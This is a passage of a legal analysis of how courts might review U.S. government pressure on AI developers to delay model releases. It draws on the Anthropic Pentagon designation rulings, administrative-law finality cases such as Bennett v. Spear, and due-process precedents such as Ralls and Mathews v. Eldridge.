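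Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She thought "manipulate" in the statute meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, while the majority accepted a meaning broad enough to cover turning a doorknob. She would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute, so she did not decide the First Amendment question.

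The different statutes explain only part of the conflict, since both courts also considered whether the government had retaliated against speech. The appeals court has a good argument on timing, because Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term. But Lin's explanation fits the scale of the response better. If the department had only wanted a supplier without restrictions, it could have ended the contract, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Lin was also judging more of the government's actions, including Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. A designation limited to military systems is easier to attribute to a failed negotiation.

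On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

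### What the rulings mean for release requests

Both courts dealt with a company that refused a demand and was punished. OpenAI agreed to the request it received, so it has no punishment to challenge as retaliation. It would have to argue that the request itself was coercive, and neither court decided whether Hegseth's ultimatum was unlawfully coercive.

Lin's ruling would help a developer that criticised a request to delay a release and then received an export-control letter, especially if officials complained about the criticism. Her reasoning also covers private explanations, so a developer might be protected when it tells officials why it thinks their finding is wrong. But she did not hold that the First Amendment lets a company refuse whatever officials ask. Her decision does not bind other judges. Few officials will record their motives as openly as Hegseth and Michael did.

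Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, officials can answer a retaliation claim by saying they acted because the developer refused their request, and would have done so regardless of what the developer said. They could make this argument about the June shutdown, since the administration says it restricted Fable because Anthropic would not fix or withdraw the model. If a court believed that, a retaliation claim would probably fail even if officials also disliked Amodei's views.

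The D.C. Circuit case is of limited help here because the court was considering the government as a customer. Katsas concluded that the First Amendment did not require the government to continue a contract it thought dangerous. An official who asks a developer to delay a public release is trying to control what everyone else can use. The statute in that case gives the Pentagon power over its own supply chain but not over public releases.

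The answer also assumes that the refusal was not itself speech. If releasing a model is expression, officials who punish a developer for refusing to delay are punishing speech. The government could then lose even if it proved that the developer's opinions had nothing to do with the punishment.

### Applying the test to a finding, a request and a threat

The courts' four-factor test is easier to apply to extreme cases than to the GPT-5.6 request. The table is based on the provisional assumption that releasing a model is speech.

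| Factor | Published finding with no request | The GPT-5.6 request | Request with an express threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Measurements and comparisons | Reportedly a request, but the full exchange is not public | A demand, perhaps with a deadline |
| Authority | CAISI has no power over releases | The two White House offices that made the request do not issue export licences, but the Commerce Secretary discussed the model with Altman | The official has the power to punish or can involve someone who does |
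| Recipient's reaction | May fear bad publicity | OpenAI called its decision voluntary but objected to the process | Has every reason to feel threatened |
| Consequences of refusing | None mentioned | No public report of any | Stated openly |
| Likely result | Persuasion | Uncertain | Coercion |

#### A published finding

Suppose CAISI publishes a report finding that a new American model can break into well-defended networks, and no official contacts the developer. Customers might cancel orders and the developer might postpone the launch, but a court would be very unlikely to call this coercion. The Rhode Island book commission's lists were also opinions, but they came with reminders about prosecution.

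A finding could therefore become part of a threat later. If the Commerce Department sent the CAISI report to the developer, copied its export-control bureau, and asked about the launch date, the developer would have good reason to read the report as a threat. A judge would consider the whole exchange, even if every sentence in the report were accurate.

#### The GPT-5.6 request

The timing would be OpenAI's strongest evidence of coercion. The request came within two weeks of the Anthropic shutdown, after an official had said that models at Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. Altman also discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, so Altman could have thought of export controls even if Lutnick didn't mention them.

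OpenAI's public description of its decision as voluntary would not settle whether the request was coercive. In the Backpage case, the court ruled against the sheriff even though Visa denied that it felt threatened. A company that needs officials' goodwill for its next model also has an obvious reason not to accuse them of coercion.

The government could reply that OpenAI must point to something officials communicated to it, beyond its own fear of being treated as a competitor had been. If a recent penalty turned every later request into a threat, an agency that had just used its powers could not ask for voluntary cooperation. OpenAI had also expected that it might have to stagger the release, and may have agreed partly because it thought a short preview was reasonable.

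On the public evidence, a coercion claim by OpenAI would be stronger than the one against Senator Warren, who had no power over Amazon, but weaker than the one against the sheriff, who cited a criminal statute. A judge could reasonably let the claim go forward so OpenAI could obtain officials' messages and question them under oath. The result would then depend on what the officials had said. OpenAI would probably win if they had sent a message such as "you saw what happened to Fable." The government should win if the record showed that officials had offered to help with testing and accepted that the company might say no.

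#### A request with a threat

If an official tells a developer to hold its model or face a licence requirement, there is little doubt that the request is coercive. Hegseth's February ultimatum took this form, although he wanted looser restrictions on a model rather than a delay. The White House says it also threatened Anthropic with export controls before June 12.

The export power may not cover hosted models, but that would not help the official, since the sheriff in the Backpage case also lacked the power to carry out his threat. If anything, a threat that the official may lack the power to carry out is worse, because the developer gives up something the government might not have been able to win in court.

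The official's better defence is that the threat gave fair notice of lawful enforcement. The 1963 ruling allows officials to give genuine advice on obeying the law. New York's regulator allegedly used insurance violations to suppress unrelated advocacy, whereas a Commerce official who threatens to require a licence because a model can help foreign spies is using the licensing power against a danger it covers. If release is only conduct, this defence should usually defeat a First Amendment claim, and the developer would have to argue that the department exceeded its statutory powers. If release is speech, the government would still have to justify the licence requirement itself.

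### The government's duty to warn

The government's best argument is that officials must be able to warn a developer about a serious danger. The First Amendment restricts how the government treats other people's speech but does not stop officials from expressing their own views. Suppose the National Security Agency learns that a model can break into hospital networks and that a foreign group plans to use it. It would be strange if the Constitution required the agency to stay silent until Congress passed a licensing law. A private request may also be safer than a public order, which could reveal the flaw to attackers.

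The argument is especially strong when the developer knows less than the government. A company can test its own model, but it may not know which hospitals are vulnerable or what a foreign intelligence service is planning. Officials who share that information help the company make a better-informed decision of its own, even if they ask it to wait. Courts also tend to defer to the executive on such predictions. In Anthropic's case, Katsas wrote that it was for the president and the defence secretary to balance the competing risks of military AI.

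A duty to warn does not explain why officials would need to punish a company that hears the warning and disagrees. It also justifies a specific warning much better than a vague one. Anthropic says the June 12 call gave it little to evaluate except the government's power. Lin similarly wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics.

Secrecy makes this harder, because officials sometimes cannot reveal their best evidence. They could still describe the dangerous capability in general terms, brief the developer's staff who have security clearances, and state in writing that the developer is free to refuse. But after the June shutdown, a developer might doubt that assurance, especially if it came from the department that had sent the letter.

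## When a court can review a safety finding

A developer that cannot prove a threat, or cannot persuade a judge that its model is speech, may still be able to challenge the government under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a federal agency's action if it is arbitrary or contrary to law. The developer could argue that evaluators misread their own test results, or that officials skipped a step Congress required, without having to show that anyone meant to coerce it. But unless another statute provides for review, a court will hear these arguments only if the agency's action is final, and most safety findings are not.

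### The two-part test

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Bureau of Reclamation runs the Klamath Project, a system of reservoirs and irrigation canals in Oregon and California. In 1992 it told the Fish and Wildlife Service that the project might affect two endangered fish, the Lost River sucker and the shortnose sucker. The Service replied with a "biological opinion", a written assessment that the Endangered Species Act requires in such cases. It concluded that the project was likely to jeopardise the fish, and that the bureau could avoid this by keeping two reservoirs above minimum levels. The bureau said it would comply. Two irrigation districts and the operators of two ranches, who expected to receive less water, then sued the Service but not the bureau.

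The government argued that the Service had only given advice and that the bureau was responsible for deciding how to run the project. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, accepted that the opinion was advisory in theory but found that it had "a powerful coercive effect" on the bureau. Along with the opinion, the Service had issued a statement allowing the bureau to harm some of the fish if it met certain conditions. If the bureau ignored those conditions, it would lose that permission and risk civil and criminal penalties.

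An agency's action is final if it meets two conditions. It must complete the agency's decision-making, so a tentative view does not count, and it must determine someone's rights or obligations or have legal consequences. The biological opinion met the second condition because it changed the law that applied to the bureau, which could now harm the fish only on the Service's terms.

Advice that the recipient can't realistically refuse isn't necessarily reviewable in court. Scalia treated the Service's opinion as final because of its legal effect. He discussed its coercive effect when deciding whether the ranchers had standing, since he had to trace their loss of water to the Service. A developer whose customers cancelled orders after an unfavourable safety finding could probably trace its losses to the finding, but it would struggle to show that the finding had changed anyone's legal position.

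When a finding does have that effect, the affected company can challenge it in court before the agency that receives it acts. In *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries* (2011), a federal appeals court let insecticide manufacturers challenge a biological opinion before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had decided whether to renew their products' registrations.

### Practical and legal consequences

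The Supreme Court applied the test more generously in *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co.* (2016). Three companies wanted to mine peat on a site in Minnesota. The Corps issued a formal determination that the site contained "waters of the United States" because its wetlands had a significant connection to a river about 120 miles away, so the companies needed a Clean Water Act permit to discharge material there. One study found that the average applicant for such a permit spent 788 days and more than $270,000. A company that went ahead without one risked penalties of up to $37,500 a day and possibly prosecution.

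The determination did not order the companies to do anything, but the Court held that it was final. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that if the Corps had found no such waters, the companies would have been protected from government lawsuits for five years. The adverse determination had a legal consequence because it denied them this protection. He added that they could go to court without first digging and waiting for the government to sue.

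Roberts called the Court's approach to finality "pragmatic", but the justices disagreed about how far practical effects count. Justice Elena Kagan considered the five-year protection central to the result. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg did not rely on it and thought it enough that the determination was definitive and had "an immediate and practical impact". Her view would help AI developers much more, because a safety finding can have a large practical impact without changing anyone's legal protection. But no other justice joined her opinion, and the Court left open whether an action that meets only the first condition can ever be final.

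### Two findings about cancer

Two courts reached opposite results in cases about government reports that named a cause of cancer. In *Tozzi v. U.S. Department of Health & Human Services* (2001), the department had moved dioxin from the "reasonably anticipated" to the "known" category in its official list of human carcinogens. Brevet Industries made plastic connectors for open-heart surgery. Burning the plastic releases dioxin, and more than 95% of the company's sales depended on the medical industry continuing to use the plastic.

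The department pointed out that it published the list "for informational purposes only" and took no action against the substances on it. The D.C. Circuit still held that it could review the listing, because other agencies had written rules that depended on it. The workplace safety regulator, for example, required manufacturers to label every listed substance as a carcinogen.

The tobacco industry lost a similar argument in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002). In a 1993 report, the EPA classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. Tobacco companies sued and persuaded a district judge to vacate much of the report. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit ordered the case dismissed, more than nine years after the companies sued.

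The agency that manages federal vehicles had banned smoking in them partly because of the EPA's report, but the judges attributed the ban to that agency's own choice. No rule automatically gave the EPA's classification legal force in the way the labelling rule had for dioxin's. Congress had also forbidden the EPA to use this research programme to regulate anyone.

The size of the harm therefore doesn't explain the different results. Judge Emory Widener acknowledged that the EPA's report affected "the livelihood of thousands". But he thought that if pressure on third parties were enough, companies could challenge almost any government publication in court. In his view, they should instead use "the political process" to object to controversial research.

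The tobacco companies had also called the report "de facto regulation". Widener replied that treating it as regulation, when Congress had authorised none, would upset the whole statutory scheme. Similar reasoning could weaken an AI developer's case. The developer could cite section 3(c) of EO 14409, which disclaims any mandatory licensing power, to argue that officials had exceeded the order. But the government could cite the same words to argue that a finding under section 3 has no legal force and is therefore not final. The comparison is imperfect because the tobacco case depended on a statute rather than a president's order.

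The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, similarly dismissed the chemical company Chemours's challenge to a 2022 EPA health advisory about a chemical in drinking water, because the advisory was not final. In *Ocean County Landfill Corp. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, judges repeated an earlier ruling that a federal agency's notice does not become final just because a state official relies on it.

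Brevet got its review but lost on the merits. It complained that the department had relied partly on evidence about how dioxin acts in the body, when its criteria for a "known" carcinogen required studies of people. The department read the last paragraph of its criteria as allowing the other evidence in both categories, including "known". The judges deferred to that reading, partly because the paragraph was not indented like the ones about a single category. A panel of outside scientific advisers had voted against the change, but this did not alter the result. Even if a developer gets a judge to review a technical finding, the judge may be reluctant to question it.

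### When a voluntary programme needs public comment

The APA also normally requires an agency to publish a proposal and invite public comment before it adopts a binding rule. An agency can issue guidance without taking these steps. In a general statement of policy, for example, an agency explains how it expects to use its discretion but remains free to decide each case differently. An agency that wants to move quickly therefore has a reason to label a binding rule as guidance, and courts look at the document's effect as well as its label.

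The clearest example for AI is *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor* (1999). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had selected about 12,500 relatively dangerous workplaces and planned to inspect every one by the end of 1999. An employer could cut its chance of inspection by 70 to 90% by joining a "Cooperative Compliance Program", which required it to adopt a safety programme that went beyond the law's requirements. Of the roughly 12,000 employers OSHA invited, 87% accepted, according to the trade article *OSHA resumes traditional enforcement*.

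OSHA argued that the programme was voluntary because employers faced no penalty for declining. Judge Douglas Ginsburg of the D.C. Circuit answered that an inspection could be as burdensome as a fine, and called the programme's voluntary form "a veil for the threat it obscures". The court also found that the programme was not a statement of policy, because OSHA's inspectors had no discretion to skip a non-participant. It struck the programme down but left OSHA free to adopt it again after public comment.

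This is probably the best precedent for a developer arguing that a voluntary arrangement is a mandate. The high participation rate did not count in OSHA's favour, and Ginsburg expressly included employers that had given in. But OSHA had put the consequence of refusing in writing, applied it to thousands of workplaces and made it automatic. No official has published anything comparable about AI models. The court also heard the case under a workplace safety statute with its own route to an appeals court, so it did not apply the Supreme Court's two-part test. Judge Laurence Silberman agreed with the majority about the need for public comment but dissented because he thought the challengers should have started in a district court.

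### How the rules apply to four acts

The government can influence a release through a published report, a designation, a phone call or a licence requirement. The table shows whether a court could likely review each of these under existing law. No court has ruled on that question in a dispute over an AI model's release.

| Act | Is it final? | Did it need public comment? | What else blocks review? |
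|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI report on a model | Almost certainly not | No | No statute sets a standard for the tests |
| NSA designation of a covered frontier model | Probably not, unless it triggers a legal duty | Not for one model, but arguably for the general threshold | Secrecy and judges' deference on security |
| Oral release request | Very unlikely | No, unless it applies a settled general policy | The official may not work for an "agency", and there may be no record |
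| Is-informed letter | Yes, by the ordinary test | No, because Congress exempted it | The export statute excludes APA review |

#### A CAISI report

Like the EPA's report on second-hand smoke, a CAISI report that only measures a model's abilities leaves customers, investors and other officials to decide for themselves how to respond. Because the report contains no instructions on how to behave, CAISI does not have to invite public comment before publishing it.

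This would change if another agency wrote a rule that depended on CAISI's findings. For example, if a procurement rule barred federal agencies from buying any model whose safeguards CAISI had rated as weak, the rating would work like the dioxin listing, and a developer could probably challenge it before losing a contract.

A developer would also need grounds for the challenge. In the Klamath case, the ranchers could rely on a statute that required the Service to use the best scientific and commercial data available, and Brevet could cite the health department's published criteria. Congress has not told CAISI how to test a model. A developer could still argue that a finding contradicted CAISI's own data, but it would be harder to show that evaluators had chosen the wrong test.

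#### An NSA designation

When the NSA's director designates a covered frontier model, the decision appears to complete the agency's work on that question. The second condition is harder to meet, because a developer that refuses early access faces no penalty under EO 14409, whereas the peat companies risked heavy fines.

The peat companies' case suggests one way a designation could become final. If officials promised not to restrict models below the threshold, a developer whose model was above it would lose the benefit of that promise, much as the companies lost their five-year protection. Developers would welcome such a promise because it would make their plans more secure, but it would also make officials' adverse decisions easier to challenge.

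It is unknown whether the secret August framework contains anything like this. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the framework covered. A duty or promise in the text could change the analysis.

The NSA can designate one model without public comment because it is applying a standard to a single case. The threshold looks more like a rule, since it applies to every developer. The government could argue that a threshold for a voluntary process binds no one. It could also cite the APA's exemption of military and foreign affairs functions from the comment requirement, since the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

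Georgetown law professor Donohue (2026) found that courts have narrowed the foreign affairs part of that exemption and that the APA applies to a growing number of national security measures. But a classified measure of hacking skill is close to what the military part is for, and a judge would be unlikely to make the NSA publish it. A developer would have a better case if officials used the threshold to control commercial releases rather than to decide which models the government should test.

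#### An oral release request

If an official phones a developer and asks it to wait, the call may not count as agency action. The APA's definition covers a "rule, order, license, sanction, relief, or the equivalent", and a request does not clearly fit any of these. Even if a judge read the definition broadly, officials could still say that talks were continuing and that the developer remained free to launch.

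Whether a court can review a finding also depends on who called, because the APA does not apply to the president, who is not an agency. In the tobacco case, the Fourth Circuit cited two Supreme Court decisions to explain the consequences. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts had lost a seat in Congress after a census and challenged the Commerce Secretary's population report. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), opponents of a shipyard's closure challenged the recommendations behind it. Both challenges failed because the reports were advice to the president, who made the final decision, and the APA did not allow review of that decision either.

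If the NSA sent the president a worrying finding about an AI model, and the president then phoned the developer, courts could not review either step under the APA. The developer could still bring a constitutional claim, such as one based on free speech.

The request to OpenAI came from two White House offices, whose status as agencies is less clear. Courts generally ask whether such an office does more than advise and assist the president. In 1971 the D.C. Circuit treated the predecessor of today's White House science office as an agency because it also evaluated federal research programmes. How a court would classify the Office of the National Cyber Director is uncertain.

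A developer might do better to challenge any general policy behind the call. If officials had firmly decided to impose a licence requirement on every developer that refused, that policy would resemble OSHA's plan to inspect every employer that declined to join its programme. But the evidence of a settled policy is weak. An unnamed official said in June that models at Mythos's level would need to go through the administration, but did not say what would happen to a developer that refused. A judge would probably want an internal memo or similar instructions given to several companies.

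#### An is-informed letter

The June letter to Anthropic easily meets the ordinary test of finality. Lutnick had made his decision, the requirement took effect at once, and Anthropic risked criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Although Trump had directed him to act, Lutnick used powers Congress gave the Secretary, so the letter was an agency's action rather than the president's.

Congress has nevertheless ruled out the usual kind of court challenge. *Administrative procedure*, section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts functions exercised under the export control statute from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, with two exceptions that do not cover letters of this kind. The department therefore did not have to seek public comment, and a court could not set the letter aside under the APA merely because Lutnick's reasons were poor.

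A company can still argue that the department acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, but it will rarely win. The D.C. Circuit explained why in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). The department had restricted exports to Changji, which ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, because it concluded that the company used forced labour. Changji denied this and also argued that the statute's provision on listing foreign companies mentioned threats such as terrorism and weapons but not human rights.

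The court rejected the argument. Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic, held that an ordinary mistake in reading a statute does not justify review. The challenger must show that the department plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". Quoting an earlier case, he called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The statute also lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry it out that the law does not prohibit, and Katsas thought this covered Changji's listing.

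This standard weakens some of the best arguments against the June letter. Many rest on the department's own regulations, such as its rule on what counts as releasing technology to a foreigner. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable adds that the regulations exempt software a company has already distributed widely. But Katsas doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* when it only breaks its own regulations. He also refused to infer a limit on the department's power from a bill Congress had not yet enacted. A developer that relied on the pending Remote Access Security Act to show that the department lacks power over hosted models would face the same objection.

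The argument that the department skipped the required process for identifying emerging technologies would be stronger, because Congress wrote the steps into the statute, whereas Changji had asked the court to infer a prohibition from silence. The department could respond that its general power to take other necessary action allowed it to act without that process. That power does not extend to actions the law prohibits, so the outcome would depend on whether Congress made the process mandatory or offered it as one option.

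Courts can also hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee dismissed by the CIA could not challenge the decision under the APA but could bring constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly excluded them. A developer could therefore argue that an export letter violated its right to free speech or due process. The department lifted the June restriction before a court could decide the scope of these exceptions.

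### Deference on national security

When a judge reaches the merits, the government gets more deference if it acted to protect national security. In Changji's case, the standard of review already favoured the department, and Katsas added further deference for statutes about foreign policy and security. Judges have good reasons to be cautious about second-guessing a prediction that Russian intelligence could use a model, since officials may have evidence that a court can't easily test.

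Courts have found it harder to justify deferring to agencies on the meaning of statutes since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), when the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) argued that the change is a particular concern for agencies such as BIS, which relies heavily on broad terms such as "national security". Donohue also found judges less willing to defer in this area.

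The ruling may have little effect on an is-informed letter, however. The Supreme Court based it on the APA's instructions to judges, and those instructions do not apply under the export statute. A developer could argue that judges should interpret statutes independently in every case, but it would still have to satisfy the *ultra vires* test. The ruling should matter more for agency actions that remain under the APA. In those cases, a developer would do better to dispute what a statute allows than how dangerous its model is.

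### Why informal pressure is harder to review

Outside export controls, an official's action is generally harder for a court to review the less formal it is. Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, traced part of the problem to the second condition for finality, which overlaps with the test for whether a document is a binding rule or only guidance. This overlap seems to prevent courts from reviewing guidance until the agency takes enforcement action.

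To challenge a supposedly voluntary request in court, a developer must show that the request has legal consequences. That is much of what it would need to prove to win a claim that officials should have invited public comment. If it can't show this, it must wait for enforcement, which it will never face if it obeys the request.

Suppose an official wants a developer to delay a release by 30 days. If the official issues a written order with reasons under a statute, the developer can challenge the reasons, and a judge may find that the official misunderstood the law. If the official instead phones and asks the developer to wait, the call may delay the release just as long, but a judge has no decision to set aside. This gives an official who expects a legal challenge a reason to phone rather than issue an order.

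Heath (2026) made a related criticism in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* four days before the June letter, arguing that EO 14409 rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and judicial accountability. The order's supporters could answer that a voluntary process is easier to correct than a binding rule and leaves developers free to refuse. That answer depends on whether developers can refuse safely, which judges have little opportunity to examine under the finality test.

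Loosening the test would also have drawbacks. Widener's concern about government research applies directly to CAISI. If a developer could sue over every unfavourable report, evaluators might publish less or soften their conclusions, and a small agency could spend years defending one paper. The two-part test protects both those evaluators and an official who phones a developer with a request, because neither a measurement nor a request has legal effect. To review the request without opening the research to lawsuits, judges would have to consider whether an official had asked the developer to do something and what the developer could expect if it refused.

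## Whether a developer is owed notice, reasons and a hearing

A developer that cannot use the APA may still claim that officials violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. This claim is about procedure, so a developer could win even if its model was dangerous. The developer would have to show that it lost a protected interest before a court would decide what notice or hearing the government owed. Many developers could not show this, because neither a damaging report nor a delay they freely agreed to is likely to count as such a loss.

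### Damage to reputation

In December 1972 two police chiefs in the Louisville area gave about 800 merchants a flyer showing "active shoplifters". It included a photograph of Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer whom police had arrested for shoplifting the year before. No court had convicted him, and a judge dismissed the charge shortly after the flyer went out. His supervisor let him keep his job but warned him not to get into a similar situation. Davis sued, arguing that the police had branded him a criminal without a hearing.

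Davis lost at the Supreme Court in *Paul v. Davis* (1976). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a person's reputation alone is neither liberty nor property. Due process protects against reputational harm only if the government also changes the person's legal status, a rule that lawyers call "stigma plus". Rehnquist contrasted Davis with a Wisconsin woman whom officials had listed as an excessive drinker. State law then made it a crime to sell her alcohol, so she had lost a right that other adults had.

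Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the police could now condemn innocent people as criminals without a trial. Many scholars agreed. One, whom Mitnick quotes in a law review article, called the ruling "one of the most peculiar opinions in due process jurisprudence". Despite this criticism, the Court has since extended the rule.

If CAISI reported that a model's safeguards were weak and customers left, the developer would be in much the same position as Davis. A report that the model was unusually good at hacking might not even harm the developer's reputation, since developers advertise such results themselves. Rehnquist also cited an earlier case about the Commission on Civil Rights, whose work was similar to CAISI's. The Commission investigated complaints but could not punish anyone, and its fact-finding did not deprive the people it investigated of their rights, even though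 they might lose their jobs as a result.

A developer has a better claim if the government also shuts it out of a market. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Lin found that Anthropic had a protected liberty interest because officials had both labelled it a security risk and barred it from government work.

### The Attorney General's list

In 1947 the Attorney General put three organisations on a list used to judge the loyalty of federal employees, and later labelled them "Communist". He gave them no notice, evidence or hearing. One was the Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee, a charity that had distributed more than $1.2 million in aid to refugees from the Spanish Civil War. Supporters stopped donating, and the charity had trouble finding places to meet.

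In *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1951), the government argued that the Attorney General had not ordered the groups that sued to do anything. The U.S. Supreme Court let their lawsuits continue, but no opinion had majority support. Justice Harold Burton thought the groups could sue without such an order, though he decided the case on the narrower ground that the Attorney General had exceeded the president's instructions. Justice Felix Frankfurter relied on due process and warned against the "secret, one-sided determination of facts". He conceded that a hearing might matter less for technical questions that experts could settle by demonstration. The government could cite that concession in a dispute over a model's test scores.

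Rehnquist later read the case narrowly. By his count, at least six of the eight participating justices thought the stigma was not enough without some legal effect. The three groups had suffered such effects, because all had lost their federal tax exemptions and members who worked for the government risked losing their jobs.

The NSA's designation of a covered frontier model resembles the list in that officials single out a product using evidence its maker may never see. But under EO 14409 the developer loses no legal right as a result. Its claim to notice, reasons and a hearing would be much stronger if the Commerce Department began requiring an export licence for every designated model.

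### What the government owed a wind farm company

Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon near a Navy site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, decided the deal threatened national security. It stopped construction and restricted Ralls's access to the land. President Barack Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

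Ralls had submitted a written notice to CFIUS, given its officials a presentation and answered their questions, but nobody had shown it the evidence against the deal. Ralls won in the D.C. Circuit in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014) describes this as the first time a federal court had considered how due process applied to the committee.

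Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented in Anthropic's Pentagon case, held that officials must do the following before the president blocks a deal:

- tell the company what they plan to do
- give it the unclassified evidence they are relying on
- let it rebut that evidence

The meetings with CFIUS were not enough, because Ralls could not address concerns it did not know about. The government could keep classified evidence secret, but national security did not excuse it from sharing the rest. Judge Henderson did not require Ralls to prove that a fairer process would have changed President Obama's mind.

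The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself, but she held that they could still review the procedure. The president did not have to explain his thinking or hold a hearing himself, because a fair process at CFIUS was enough. By the same reasoning, a president who wanted to stop a model's release could leave it to the Commerce Department to share the evidence and hear the developer's answer.

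The government had also argued that Ralls bought the companies knowing that the president might undo the deal. Henderson replied that Ralls owned them outright once the purchase closed, and that the government cannot escape due process merely by announcing that it may take property later. She added that Ralls had not given up its rights by failing to seek approval in advance. A developer that skipped the voluntary testing under EO 14409 could likewise argue that it had kept its rights, although a judge might consider the missed opportunity when deciding what further procedure it was owed.

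#### Whether an unreleased model is protected property

The law firm Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) says the ruling's effect on most deals is unclear. Companies usually notify CFIUS before a purchase closes, when they do not yet own anything the government could take. A developer with an unreleased model is in a better position, because it already owns the model and needs no licence to sell it in the United States. But it may not have customers for the model yet, and it would still own the model after a delay.

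Due process can apply even when a loss of property is temporary. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court held that it applied when the authorities took a stove and a stereo from a customer who had fallen behind on payments, even though she might get them back. A 30-day ban on selling a frontier model is a much larger loss, but no court has decided whether it is a loss of property.

Export restrictions are harder to challenge on this ground. The government could argue that any right to sell abroad is conditional, because exporters know they may need a licence. Henderson distinguished Ralls from a company whose claim to Iranian assets had depended on a licence the president could revoke at any time. Anthropic looks more like Ralls, because it had been selling Fable 5 without a licence until the June letter. But the government has long had broad control over foreign trade, so a court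 could easily decide that Anthropic's right to sell abroad was conditional too.

### A delay the developer agrees to

If a developer freely agrees to wait, the government has taken nothing from it. Courts face a similar question when a public employee resigns under pressure and then complains that there was no hearing. They generally presume the resignation was voluntary, even if the alternative was unpleasant. In *Hargray v. City of Hallandale* (1995), a federal appeals court considered whether the employee had a real alternative, understood the choice, had reasonable time to decide, could choose the date of departure and had a lawyer's advice.

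Most of these points would count against OpenAI. It had good lawyers and had known for weeks that it might need to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. No public evidence shows that officials told it what would happen if it refused. Its best argument is that it did not control the end date, since it waited for the administration's approval. Unless private messages contain a threat, a court would probably find that OpenAI had consented.

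Officials may therefore owe a company evidence and a chance to respond if they order it to delay a release, but they probably owe it neither if they persuade it to delay.

### The balance for a 30-day hold

Suppose officials use a legal power to order a developer to delay the release of a new model for 30 days because of a classified test result, and a court finds that the order takes away a protected interest. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court would then weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with better procedures, and the government's interest, including the burden of those procedures.

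In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court held that officials did not have to give George Eldridge a full evidentiary hearing before ending his disability benefits. Their decision that he could work depended largely on doctors' reports, and he had already had a chance to answer the agency's reasons in writing. If he won later, he would get all the missed payments, according to a legal encyclopedia's account of the case. A developer, however, could not expect the government to repay profits lost to a mistaken hold on a model's release. If each day of delay cost the developer $10 million, an invented figure, a 30-day hold would cost it $300 million.

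#### How often a test result might be wrong

Even a fairly good test can produce many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. In another invented example, officials test 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous enough to justify a hold. The test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others. Officials would therefore flag nine dangerous models and nine safe ones, so half of the holds would be mistakes.

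Now suppose that developers can see and answer the results, and that this exposes six of the nine false alarms. Only three of the remaining 12 holds would be mistakes, and developers would save $1.8 billion. A developer might also talk officials out of a correct finding. If that happened once, developers would avoid seven holds and save $2.1 billion, and letting them respond would still be worthwhile unless releasing the dangerous model 30 days early did more than $2.1 billion in damage. Judges do not calculate the balance this way, and the damage from a model that could help make a biological weapon might be far larger.

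Developers can catch errors that outsiders miss. For example, evaluators often test a model with its safeguards removed, and an official might mistake the result for a description of the product that customers will use. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only during the lawsuit, and it then told the court that the department had misunderstood how its technology worked.

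#### The government's need for speed and secrecy

The strongest argument for a hearing before the hold begins is probably that the government has less need for speed while the public cannot yet use the model. Officials could give the developer a few days to respond during the testing period without exposing anyone to an attack.

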